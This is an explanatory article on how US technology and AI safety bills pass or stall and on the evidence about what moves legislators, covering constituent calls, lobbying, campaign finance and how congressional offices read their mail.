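# What moves legislators on technology regulation

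## How does a technology bill become law in the United States, and where can outsiders influence it?

Technology law in the United States comes from statutes that Congress and the state legislatures pass, rules that agencies write under those statutes, and court rulings. Statutes matter most, since an agency can regulate only where a legislature has given it the power. Legislators have used them to decide how companies may handle personal data, when online platforms are legally responsible for what their users post and, in a few states since 2025, what developers of the most capable AI models must do to prevent severe harm. Laws of this newest kind are usually called AI safety legislation and may require safety plans, incident reports or audits.

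Outsiders have five main ways to influence legislators. Constituent contact means calls, letters, emails and visits from residents of the legislator's district or state. Lobbying is paid or organised direct communication with legislators and their staff. Campaign contributions are gifts of money to a candidate's own campaign. Outside election spending pays for advertising and other campaigning by groups that act independently of the candidate. Public attention, which political scientists call salience, is how much voters and the press notice an issue. The effect each can have depends a good deal on timing, because the power to stop a bill changes hands several times before it becomes law.

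### An imagined AI bill, from draft to signature

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives wants developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to a federal agency. Only members may introduce bills, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The member's staff draft the text with nonpartisan lawyers in the Legislative Counsel's office. Outside groups can have a lot of influence at this stage. They can find a sponsor, supply proposed text, argue about which models the bill covers or how many days a company has to report, and ask their supporters to press other members to co-sponsor it.

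The Speaker then refers the bill to the committee with jurisdiction, and most bills go no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair also normally chooses the text for the markup, which may differ from the sponsor's. Outside groups try to testify at hearings, brief committee staff and draft amendments for sympathetic members. Opponents of a bill have an easier job, since they only need the chair to do nothing. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority, so the outcome is usually settled before the committee votes.

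If the committee approves the bill, it goes on a calendar, and majority party leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. They can bring it up under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set the terms of debate and decide which amendments members may offer. Political scientists call this power of chairs and leaders agenda control. Because of it, lobbyists focus on a handful of people, and a bill with majority support can still fail to get a vote.

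Once the imagined bill passes the House, it goes to the Senate, where its odds are poor. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) followed House-passed bills through three Congresses between 2017 and 2023. In each, between 56 and 61 per cent died without any Senate action. Twenty-eight per cent became law as standalone bills.

A Senate committee chair has the same freedom to ignore the bill. On the floor, the majority leader can bring it up at once if no senator objects. A senator can place a "hold" on the bill by warning the leader that they will object. The alternative is cloture, a slower process in which 16 senators sign a motion to limit debate, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must agree. Final passage then takes only a simple majority, but supporters may need 60 votes to begin debating the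 bill and 60 again to end debate, so 41 senators can block it. Because floor time is scarce, an opposing group benefits from having even one senator willing to place a hold.

Both chambers must pass identical text. If the Senate has changed the bill, the chambers trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, and a small number of members and staff negotiate the final wording. Lobbyists who lost on the floor get another chance with these negotiators. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so members usually deal with the President's objections much earlier. Outside groups also lobby the White House, because a threatened veto can end a bill months before anyone votes on it.

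### Must-pass bills and preemption

Sponsors can also get a measure into law by attaching it to a bill that Congress can hardly let fail, above all the annual defence bill. Volden and Wiseman used text analysis to trace language from bills that had died on their own into other laws. Among Senate bills that got beyond committee, 36 (7 per cent) became law inside larger packages in the 2017–2018 Congress and 102 (18 per cent) in the 2021–2022 Congress. In the next Congress, members put hundreds more into larger packages, according to the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*.

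This practice gives more influence to whoever negotiates the package. It also makes votes harder to interpret, because a senator who supports the defence bill may like the AI clause inside it, dislike it or not know it is there. The closing weeks of a Congress are the busiest time for such deals. On 30 November 2026, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, listed what members hoped to finish in under three weeks: a funding deal due by 11 December, the defence bill, a farm bill, and legislation on permitting, college athletics and stock trading by members. The imagined AI bill would compete with all of these for a place. If it failed, its sponsor would have to start again with the new Congress in January.

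Provisions attached to a bill may work against its sponsor's purpose. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal AI law could set a minimum standard and let states demand more, or it could set a weak standard and override stronger state laws. A company might therefore reasonably lobby for a weak federal safety bill that a safety group opposes. Preemption was central to the first federal fights over AI, and because of it, a bill described as "AI regulation" may not increase regulation overall.

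### Most bills end without a vote

Most bills in the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to January 2027, have stalled in committee rather than being voted down. USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026) counted 17,500 bills introduced by 2 December 2026 and 149 laws. Of those bills, 87.3 per cent went to a committee and never came out. Only 71 lost a vote on the floor of either chamber, about one for every 215 stuck in committee. DeSilver's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) found that by mid-October this Congress had passed the second-fewest laws of any in four decades at that point in its term, but a large gap between bills introduced and bills voted on is normal.

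Much research on influence relies on roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name. Members decide many other questions by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. A study of roll calls can find that money or mail changed few votes and still miss their influence on a committee chair who quietly shelved a bill.

Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda*, objected that most earlier studies, which found interest groups surprisingly weak, had taken the list of issues before Congress as given. They looked instead at what members chose to talk about, searching the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2012 for discussion of the deficit, unemployment and inequality. The deficit was a priority for business groups, and inequality was a priority for organised labour. Members paid a great deal of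 attention to the concerns of the wealthy and far less to some concerns of people on lower incomes. Because the study measured speech rather than legislation, it cannot show that any law came out differently, but it gives a reason to treat small effects on roll calls as a lower bound on influence.

### What the law allows

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, so constituents may contact their legislators as often as they like. Groups may organise calls, supply a script and pay for advertisements urging people to phone.

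Federal law bans bribery but does not limit spending on lobbying, and a well-paid lobbyist can legally have access to a committee chair. Professional lobbyists above certain thresholds must register and file quarterly reports that name their clients, the issues and the sums involved. They must also report some of their own campaign contributions. When a lobbyist collects larger sums from other donors, the campaigns and party committees that receive the money must disclose it.

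Federal law limits campaign contributions. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, lists the 2025–2026 limits in *Contribution limits*. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, which usually comes to $7,000 because the primary and the general election count separately. A political action committee (PAC) collects money and gives it to candidates, and an established PAC with several recipients may give each one up to $5,000 per election. Corporations may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may set up a PAC that employees contribute to. There is no longer an overall cap, so a donor can give the maximum to every candidate in the country.

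Outside spending has no such ceiling. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Citizens United* that corporations and unions may spend unlimited amounts on advertisements for or against candidates, provided they act independently. Soon afterwards, a federal appeals court removed the limits on contributions to committees that do only this kind of spending, known as super PACs. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) traces their origins. A super PAC may take any amount from a person, company or union, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A hybrid PAC can both give to candidates and spend independently by keeping separate bank accounts.

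The ban on coordination still allows a good deal of contact between super PACs and candidates. According to the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an advertisement counts as coordinated only if its funding, its content and the dealings between payer and candidate all meet set conditions. Asking a candidate about a policy position does not meet those conditions, as long as the answer leaves out campaign plans and needs. A super PAC can therefore ask every candidate in a race about an AI bill before deciding whom to support and whom to attack.

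Parties have even more freedom, because on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what they may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The limit for most House races had been $65,300, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the government may not restrict campaign money merely to reduce donors' influence or access, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reported. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, writing that the ruling brought back opportunities for corruption that the contribution limits were meant to check. The FEC could not offer guidance at the time because it lacked a quorum, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Supreme Court Eliminates Limits on Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026), a law firm's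 note to clients. The Congressional Research Service says the consequences are unsettled but could be larger from 2028 onwards, since the 2026 campaign was already well under way.

Companies, charities and individuals can seek public attention for an issue without anyone's permission by publishing research, talking to reporters, holding rallies and buying advertisements. Tax rules bar charities from campaigning for candidates and limit how much they may lobby.

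### Why money and votes go together even when money does nothing

Donors prefer to give to legislators who already agree with them. This is the main obstacle to measuring the effect of contributions, and an example with invented numbers shows how badly it can mislead.

Suppose 100 legislators will vote on the imagined AI bill. Fifty intend to vote for it and 50 against, and donations won't change anyone's mind. An industry PAC that opposes the bill gives $5,000 each to 40 of the opponents, to help them win re-election, and to 10 of the supporters, to stay on good terms.

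| | Voted against the bill | Voted for the bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received $5,000 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Received nothing | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The PAC spent $250,000 and changed no votes, although 80 per cent of the legislators who took its money voted the industry's way, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. The correlation between money and votes is 0.6, which is very strong for political data.

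Suppose instead that the money won over five of the ten supporters who received it. The share of recipients voting the industry's way rises to 90 per cent, and the gap to 70 points. The true effect is five votes among 50 recipients, or 10 points. The other 60 points still come from donors giving to legislators who already agreed with them. A researcher who sees only the table of votes cannot separate the two. Comparing legislators of the same party and similar ideology helps, but only as far as party and ideology capture what the donors knew. If donors instead give to waverers or opponents, a simple comparison may hide a real effect.

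It is hard to tell how much lobbying and mail influence legislators, because lobbyists spend much of their time with allies, while constituents may write more often to legislators they think will listen. The effect of public attention is also hard to isolate, because a scandal can move voters, reporters and legislators at once.

The cleanest remedy is random assignment. If a lottery decided which 50 legislators received the money, opponents and supporters would be split about evenly between the groups. If the money had no effect, about half of each group would vote against the bill. If it won over five recipients, the groups would differ by about 10 points, which would be the money's true effect. Researchers have run field experiments like this with constituent contact, randomly choosing which offices get calls, but they can hardly do the same with large cheques.

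Even these experiments are weakened by small samples. With two groups of 50, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in three, so a single experiment in a chamber of 100 could easily miss a real effect or report a false one. Legislators also talk to each other, so a call to one office may affect another that was supposed to get none.

Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can follow the same member over time. If a legislator's ideology and district stay roughly constant, they cannot explain a change in votes that follows a change in contributions. Enns and colleagues used this approach for speech and found that members who came to rely more on upper-income donors later talked more about those donors' priorities. But the money may not have caused the change in speech. Their own theory is that members talk about a group's concerns to win its support,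 so a member who had already decided to court business donors might raise the money and change the speeches as parts of one plan.

Researchers can also use outside shocks to study what moves legislators. A court ruling, a redrawn district or a donor's sudden death can change the money or pressure on a legislator for reasons unrelated to that legislator's opinions. For example, *Citizens United* overturned bans on corporate election spending in nearly half the states and changed little in the rest, so researchers could compare the two groups. The comparison is valid only if nothing else set those states apart at the same time.

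### State legislatures

Many of the best experiments come from the states, which have more chambers and far more bills than Congress. State legislators introduced over 135,500 bills in 2025, compared with just over 10,000 in Congress, according to the *2025 state sessions recap* (2025) from FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative tracking. Most state senates also have no equivalent of the 60-vote threshold, so a bill with majority support faces one fewer obstacle.

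Legislators' working conditions vary widely. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and may employ up to 18 permanent staff. Members of New Hampshire's 400-seat House each represent roughly 3,500 people, earn $100 a year and have almost no staff of their own, so a dozen calls about one bill would stand out, and the legislator would probably answer them personally. California's legislature resembles Congress, with full-time members, professional staff and large districts. Texas holds its regular session for 140 days every other year, so timing matters more there than in a body that meets all year. An effect found in New Hampshire may therefore be much smaller in Washington, where an aide logs the same dozen calls among hundreds of others.

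## Do calls and letters from constituents change votes?

Messages from constituents can change votes in state legislatures, at least on bills that get little press. In two field experiments, in New Hampshire and Michigan, a few messages raised legislators' support for a bill by about 20 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Each experiment covered a single bill and fewer than 150 legislators, so the true effects could be much smaller. No published experiment appears to measure how constituent contact affects votes in Congress.

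### Emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, a communication scholar at Michigan State University, published the first experiment, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, in 2009. He worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, though in an article for Bridge Michigan he names the American Cancer Society as his partner. He randomly assigned 120 members of New Hampshire's 424-seat legislature to a treatment group or a control group. The coalition used email software to direct its supporters' messages only to the treatment group (Porter Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*), and Bergan compared the two groups on two pivotal votes.

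Legislators in the treatment group received about three emails each and were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote the coalition's way, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people compare ways of doing good. Three emails may be significant in New Hampshire because its House districts are tiny. Most senders probably used a form letter, according to the post.

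The 20-point estimate is very imprecise. If the groups were equal in size and the vote was evenly split, a simple comparison of 60 legislators with 60 others has a 95 per cent interval of about 18 points either side, so the true effect could lie anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Statistical controls can narrow that range. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects. In a simple comparison of this size, an estimate below about 18 points would not be statistically significant, so a true effect of 8 points could reach significance only if it were overstated more than twofold. Since journals prefer significant results, 20 points is more likely to be too high than too low.

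### Phone calls in Michigan

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested phone calls on all 148 members of the Michigan legislature during a 2011 campaign by the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan. The group was campaigning for a bill, named after the student Matt Epling, that would require every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy.

A political consulting firm phoned people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, told them Epling's story and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. If they agreed, the firm immediately connected them to the legislator's office. The researchers set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls for each legislator in the treatment groups and spread the calls evenly over two weeks. The control group got none. Before randomly assigning legislators to groups, Bergan and Cole sorted them by chamber, party, district, committee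 and past position on bullying bills so that the groups would start out alike. They later checked for imbalance and found no sign of it.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes on final passage, as Bergan reported in a summary for the London School of Economics. That result was statistically significant, but with only 148 legislators in the experiment, the margin of error is probably at least about ten points either way. Talk between offices may also have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

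Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect of calls varied with ten characteristics of legislators, including the closeness of their last election, ideology, gender and term limits. Only party seemed to matter, and that result disappeared once they corrected for running ten tests. This doesn't show that calls work equally well on everyone, because a sample this small would miss all but very large differences.

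Legislators faced little pressure on the bill beyond the campaign. The alliance did little else to promote it, although some of its partners lobbied legislators directly. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but no industry stood to lose money from it.

### Why 65 calls did no more than 22

Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from constituents about most bills, so a few calls are enough to show that people care. On a bill like this one, a legislator may learn more from whether anyone called than from how many people did.

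An experiment in New Mexico supports the idea that legislators lack this information and will use it. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. But a poll includes both supporters and opponents, while the Michigan callers were all supporters, because anyone who disagreed with the script was never connected. Bergan and Cole acknowledge that constituents who make contact are not a fair sample of the district, so a successful call campaign may move a legislator towards majority opinion or away from it.

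Extra calls may also have appeared to make no difference because the study was small. If the three treatment groups and the control group were equal in size, each had about 37 legislators, and a simple comparison between two of them would miss any difference smaller than about 23 points. The group with 65 calls showed a slightly weaker effect than the others, but the gap was well within the range of chance. Doubling the calls might still add a few points.

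Extra volume may also count for less than it once did. Political scientists have long assumed that legislators respond to floods of messages because they are expensive to produce and so show real concern. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) starts from the observation that technology has removed much of that expense. If a group can generate 10,000 emails almost as cheaply as 100, the larger number is weak evidence of how strongly people feel.

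### Publicised and partisan bills

Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that get more coverage or divide the parties. The bullying bill received little press, and neither party had a settled position on it, so many legislators probably had no firm view before the calls. On a well-known bill, a legislator has already heard from party leaders, donors, reporters and voters, so another 22 calls add little.

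*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) also suggests that there is limited room for persuasion in ordinary roll-call votes. It compares 4,192 roll-call votes in ten states, on 33 laws that voters had also decided by referendum, with what each district wanted. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Their own ideology explained most of their votes, and constituent opinion came second. The study found no reliable sign that competitive elections or media attention brought legislators closer to their districts. The data do not show who received calls, but if ideology settles most votes, constituents can move only the minority of legislators whose ideology leaves them undecided.

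### Calls from constituents and calls from staff

A third experiment, Yan's unpublished *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?* (2020), compared calls from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. According to the summary in Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), staff calls made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls persuaded them.

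This fits the idea that legislators use calls to learn about their districts, since a staff member's call gives them no information about voters. The support is modest, though, because "some evidence" is weaker than the clear gain in Michigan, and finding an effect for one kind of call but not the other does not establish that the two effects differ. Establishing that requires testing the difference directly, which takes a larger sample than either comparison alone.

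Camp and colleagues, who ran experiments with lobbyists and found no effect, also give a general reason to distrust large estimates. Researchers have credited lobbyists, party leaders, the press and constituents with influence over the same votes. These influences cannot all be large, consistent and independent of one another, because votes vary only so much. Statisticians call this the piranha problem, because a small pond cannot hold many big piranhas. If three emails reliably moved votes by 20 points, legislators' positions would swing far more than they do. So legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time, and the New Hampshire and Michigan bills may have been exceptions.

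### What researchers know about Congress

Field experiments on congressional offices have measured outcomes other than votes. For *A field experiment on legislators home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope had real people send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal offices. Some letters asked for help with a service and others raised a policy issue. Both state and federal offices were more responsive to the requests for help. The researchers think legislators use good service to earn leeway on policy. If so, a grateful constituent may make it easier for a member to vote as they please. But a slow reply to a policy letter does not show that the office ignored it, and staff surveyed say personal messages influence undecided members.

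Evidence from a major bill is less encouraging. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement at several points before the House voted on it in November 1993. Those positions did not shift with opinion in members' constituencies, and the researchers suggest that interest groups may have been the main influence. They studied opinion rather than calls and letters, and members may have noticed changes in their mail that polls missed. Still, this was the kind of bill on which Bergan expects contact to have the least effect, since it was prominent and organised groups had a lot at stake.

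### How many messages does it take to change an outcome?

Messages from constituents can shift some votes without changing whether a bill passes. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. These are medians from a simulation with uncertain inputs, and the author has weak to moderate confidence in the conclusions.

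The calculation starts with the effect of messages on individual legislators, taken from the two experiments and reduced to be cautious. It then uses congressional records to find the share of past votes that would have gone the other way if support had moved by a given number of points. Together, these give the chance that one message changes an outcome, and dividing one by that chance gives the number of messages per changed outcome.

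In Michigan, calling all 148 legislators 22 times each takes 3,256 calls. At the full effect found in the experiment, support rises by 12 points. If each point has a 1.6 per cent chance of reversing the result, the campaign has about a 19 per cent chance of changing the outcome. That works out to about 17,000 calls per changed outcome. The 1.6 per cent comes from working backwards from the post's answer. The post uses an effect smaller than 12 points, so its model must contain a higher chance per point. The post's outline of the formula multiplies by the number of legislators, but in this calculation a larger chamber raises the number of messages needed, as it must, because each message reaches only one legislator.

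The estimate for Congress scales the Michigan figure up by population and then doubles it, because Congress attracts more messages per person and more advocacy of other kinds. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so this should give roughly 1.2 million messages. The published figure is nearly twice that, which suggests the model used a state population of about five million rather than Michigan's ten million.

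The 90 per cent intervals are 6,200 to 130,000 messages for Michigan and 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The top of each range is about 21 times the bottom. The calculation therefore assumes that the size of the step from Michigan to Congress is known exactly, although that step is its least certain part. A realistic interval for Congress would be much wider and would have to allow for the possibility that the messages have no effect.

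The result also depends on a choice the experimenters made. The author's table lists 22 as the average number of calls per legislator, but that was the lowest of the three targets. If the effect is 12 points however many calls arrive, the estimate changes a lot depending on which target the model uses:

| Calls per legislator | Calls to all 148 members | Gain per call (points) | Calls per changed outcome |
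|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3,256 | 0.55 | about 17,000 |
| 33 | 4,884 | 0.36 | about 25,000 |
| 65 | 9,620 | 0.18 | about 50,000 |

The true cost could also be lower than estimated. If the first five calls produced the whole effect, the cost would be less than a quarter of the lowest figure in the table, but nobody has tested five calls. The model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, since sending millions of messages cannot guarantee a result. Within that limit, 19,000 messages give about a 1 per cent chance of changing a vote in Congress.

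A more serious problem is the assumption that legislators are as easy to move on close votes as on others. Many votes in Congress are close because the parties oppose each other and almost everyone has chosen a side. Bipartisan bills with many undecided members often pass by wide margins, so a gain of a few points would not affect the outcome. Multiplying the average effect of constituent contact by the average closeness of votes therefore overstates the chance of changing the outcome. The 60-vote threshold in the Senate and leaders' power to keep a bill off the floor reduce that chance further.

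### From Michigan to Washington

One argument for scaling the number of messages by state population is that Michigan has about seven times as many people as New Hampshire, and its legislators received about seven times as many messages. But that ratio reflects how many messages the two campaigns sent, and neither experiment looked for the smallest number that works. District size is arguably a better guide to how much one message stands out. A member of the Michigan House represents about 91,000 people, about 26 times as many as a member of the New Hampshire House.

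Matching Michigan's rate of 22 calls per 91,000 people would take about 180 calls to each member of the US House, or roughly 80,000 in all. Matching New Hampshire's rate would take about 650 emails per member, or more than 280,000. Both are realistic for a national organisation, but it is much less clear that they would have the same effect, because congressional offices already receive so many contacts. According to the post, offices received 1,000 to 1,500 a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 a week more recently, though its author could not trace the newer figure to an original source. At 3,000 a week, 180 calls would make up about 3 per cent of the contacts an office receives in two weeks.

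Members of Congress also have more staff, more lobbyists and stronger party leadership than most state legislators. They may treat 180 calls as routine, particularly if the callers read from the same script. All of this evidence is consistent with an effect of a few points on an obscure bill and with no effect on a famous one. Only a large experiment could settle the matter. With 435 House members split into two equal groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 13 points but not one of 3 or 4, so researchers would have to combine several bills to detect an effect that small.

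The cost estimates have the same problems. The author puts the median cost of changing an outcome at $440,000 in Michigan and $58 million in Congress, with a 90 per cent interval for Congress of $4 million to $500 million. This works out at about $26 per message, which is the value of the volunteers' time rather than money the campaign has to raise. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but probably have less influence. The author would, with some hesitation, pay $58 million for a federal version of the AI safety laws in California and New York. But the model estimates the cost of changing one vote, and a federal law needs several favourable decisions, some of them made in private.

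### When the other side has money

None of these experiments measured the effect of calls and letters when a well-funded industry campaigns against them. In Michigan, both groups of legislators faced the same modest opposition, so the 12-point gain from calls applies to those conditions. A determined opponent could find out which members are wavering, send lobbyists to see them and buy advertisements in their districts.

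A company that opposes a bill could also pay for calls by hiring an ordinary consulting firm to find willing constituents, as the Michigan campaign did. A legislator who gets 22 calls for a bill and none against may reasonably conclude that the district supports it, but one who gets 22 on each side learns only that people disagree. Any advantage would then go to the side that can find more callers or more convincing ones, so a group with committed volunteers might still do well against a richer opponent.

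*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) found that U.S. House members were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position the more money they had received from groups on the opposite side. This pattern does not show whether calls from constituents would have changed those votes.

The Michigan experiment also did not cover the committee stage, where opponents have the greatest advantage. A committee chair's constituents could call too, but 22 calls would have to change the mind of one person, who may have promised colleagues or party leaders that the bill would not advance. No experiment has tested whether calls can do that, and random assignment is hardly possible because each committee has only one chair.

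## How do congressional offices judge what their constituents want?

Congressional offices learn what constituents want mainly by counting the messages they receive and asking organised groups, and they seldom poll their districts on policy. Their estimates can be badly wrong. In one of the largest studies of the question, state politicians underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers in their own districts by an average of 36 percentage points. Such errors may partly explain why a few calls could change votes in Michigan.

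### From the inbox to the member

Each of the 435 House offices sets its own procedures for handling constituent messages, such as an email supporting the imagined AI bill. *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices* (Abernathy, 2015) gives the fullest account of these procedures, based on a survey of 107 offices in 2013 and 2014. Its figures are old, but Wilson (2025) of the POPVOX Foundation testified to a House subcommittee that every office still uses the kind of software Abernathy described.

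A junior aide, the legislative correspondent, handles the mail, often with help from interns. Software logs emails automatically and can group those that share much of their text, which makes form-letter campaigns quick to spot. Staff have to enter phone calls by hand, and about a fifth of offices did not log them. Only ten offices logged Facebook messages.

The office then checks that the person contacting it lives in the district. The websites of about three-quarters of the offices rejected emails from ZIP codes outside the district, and staff ask callers for an address. Interest groups often deliver petitions without the signers' full addresses, and staff leave those petitions out of the database. Someone outside the district can still get past the check by typing in a false address.

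Offices then code the messages. Nearly nine offices in ten tagged each message with an issue, but only 65 per cent always recorded which side the writer took. The correspondent then finds an existing letter on the subject or drafts a new one, and a senior aide approves it. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the member also approved new replies in 42 per cent of offices. A member may therefore know what the office is telling people about a bill without knowing how many wrote or what they wanted.

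The numbers reach senior staff through a "mail report", which 92 per cent of the offices in Abernathy's study compiled, usually every week. Of the offices that said who received it, 78 per cent sent it to the chief of staff and half sent it to the member. Many reports contained little about opinion. Of 84 offices that described theirs, 41 listed only the top issues, typically three or five, and 14 listed no issues at all. Nine said they gave the numbers for and against. If a report's contents were unrelated to whether the member received it, about one office in 20 regularly gave its member a count of each side. The true share is probably higher, because some issue labels include the side, such as "pro-comprehensive immigration reform".

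A small campaign on an obscure bill could easily be missed when an office lists its top five issues. A typical office received about 1,000 contacts a week, and some heard about well over 100 issues, which works out to an average of fewer than ten contacts per issue. The lowest call target in the Michigan experiment was 22 calls over two weeks, or 11 a week, which is probably too few to make the list.

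Constituents' calls can count if the aide advising on the bill searches the office's database of them. Staff commonly do this before a vote, according to *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), which draws on interviews with 18 senior congressional staff and a survey of 101. During the 2017 fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act, one chief of staff separated people who wanted to keep the law from people who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough. Both groups opposed the bill, so a count for and against would not have shown what each group wanted instead.

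### Which messages staff take seriously

In an experiment within the survey of 101 senior staff, participants imagined that their office was considering a bill and had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about it, with similar or different wording. Staff who imagined 20 letters gave them 0.55 points more weight in their advice, on a four-point scale, than staff who imagined two. Going from 20 to 200 added only 0.15 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Similar wording reduced the weight by 0.46 points. The small gain beyond 20 letters fits the Michigan result, in which 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Together, these findings suggest that a group would do better to find 20 people who will write their own letters than 200 who will sign the same one.

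Most mail consists of form emails, which are less persuasive. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* reports that staff estimate form emails make up at least two-thirds of incoming messages, and that the share could be as high as 90 per cent. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then denied ever having contacted the office, apparently because they had forgotten signing a form email.

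The best-known staff surveys come from the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit. In its 2011 survey, the vast majority of staff said that visits, mail and questions at town hall meetings had at least some influence on undecided members. Fifty-three per cent believed that most campaigns of identical messages were sent without constituents' knowledge or approval. A later foundation survey of 138 staff, reported by The Fulcrum, was mainly about how well Congress functions, so it does little to update the earlier findings on which messages influence members.

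Staff have an obvious reason to tell surveys that constituents matter, but their offices' habits suggest less attention to them. Staff told Abernathy that they greatly value personal messages, yet only 21 offices ever attached the text of any message to the mail report, and about half did not flag personal messages in the database. The staff who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Abernathy heard from 192 offices that their rules barred them from taking part, and the survey of senior staff had a response rate under 10 per cent.

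Most staff also doubt that the mail represents the district. In the experiment, nearly two-thirds said they would be at least somewhat likely to mention the letters to the member, but only about four in ten considered them even somewhat representative. According to *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, staff pay attention to people who write even when they doubt that the rest of the district agrees, because people who write or attend meetings are more likely than most to vote, donate or volunteer.

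### Provoked petitioning

Almost nobody writes to congressional offices about most bills, so staff seek out opinions. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* calls this "provoked petitioning". An aide preparing advice on a bill lists the "stakeholders", those who stand to gain or lose from it, and asks them whether they have heard of the bill, how much it matters to them and what they think of it. On an education bill, the aide might call teachers' unions, school administrators and the state government.

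Congressional offices sometimes contact interest groups first, rather than waiting for them to ask for a meeting. One legislative director who was planning a bill began by asking firms in the affected industry what kind of legislation they would like. Staff also return to people they trust, so a group that has been useful on one bill is likely to hear from the office about the next. District staff attend meetings of chambers of commerce and civic clubs, and members visit local businesses to ask how policies would affect them. A company with a large workforce in the district can therefore be heard without asking, while residents who are vaguely worried about AI but not organised would probably not get a call.

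Employers have another advantage in how staff judge letters. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019), which analysed the same staff survey, found that staff considered letters from employees of a large local company more representative of the district than letters from people who identified themselves only as constituents.

Groups can improve their chances of being noticed by keeping in touch with congressional offices. The political scientist Kristina Miler interviewed more than 80 House members and senior staff and found that they named fewer than a third of the groups in their district with a stake in an issue. Contact was the most consistent predictor of which groups they named. If doctors called about once a month and hospital administrators never did, the legislator was three times as likely to think of the doctors when considering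 health policy. Groups that call often may also be larger or better known, so the threefold difference probably overstates the effect of the calls.

### How accurate is the picture?

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) provides the main evidence on how accurately politicians judge local opinion. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asked them to estimate support for policies in their districts, and compared the answers with a national survey large enough to estimate local opinion. The table gives six of the 2014 results. A minus sign means politicians underestimated support.

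| Policy | Actual support (%) | Politicians' average estimate (%) | Democrats' error (points) | Republicans' error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always legal | 55 | 46 | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46 | 37 | −6 | −13 |
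| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38 | 50 | +8 | +18 |

Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, and Republicans were further off. They knew which districts were more liberal than others, but their estimates were too conservative almost everywhere. The pattern was similar among incumbents, in competitive districts and when the comparison included only people who had voted. Some of the gap may reflect realism, because a policy that 84 per cent of people support in a one-line survey question could lose support once opponents campaign against it.

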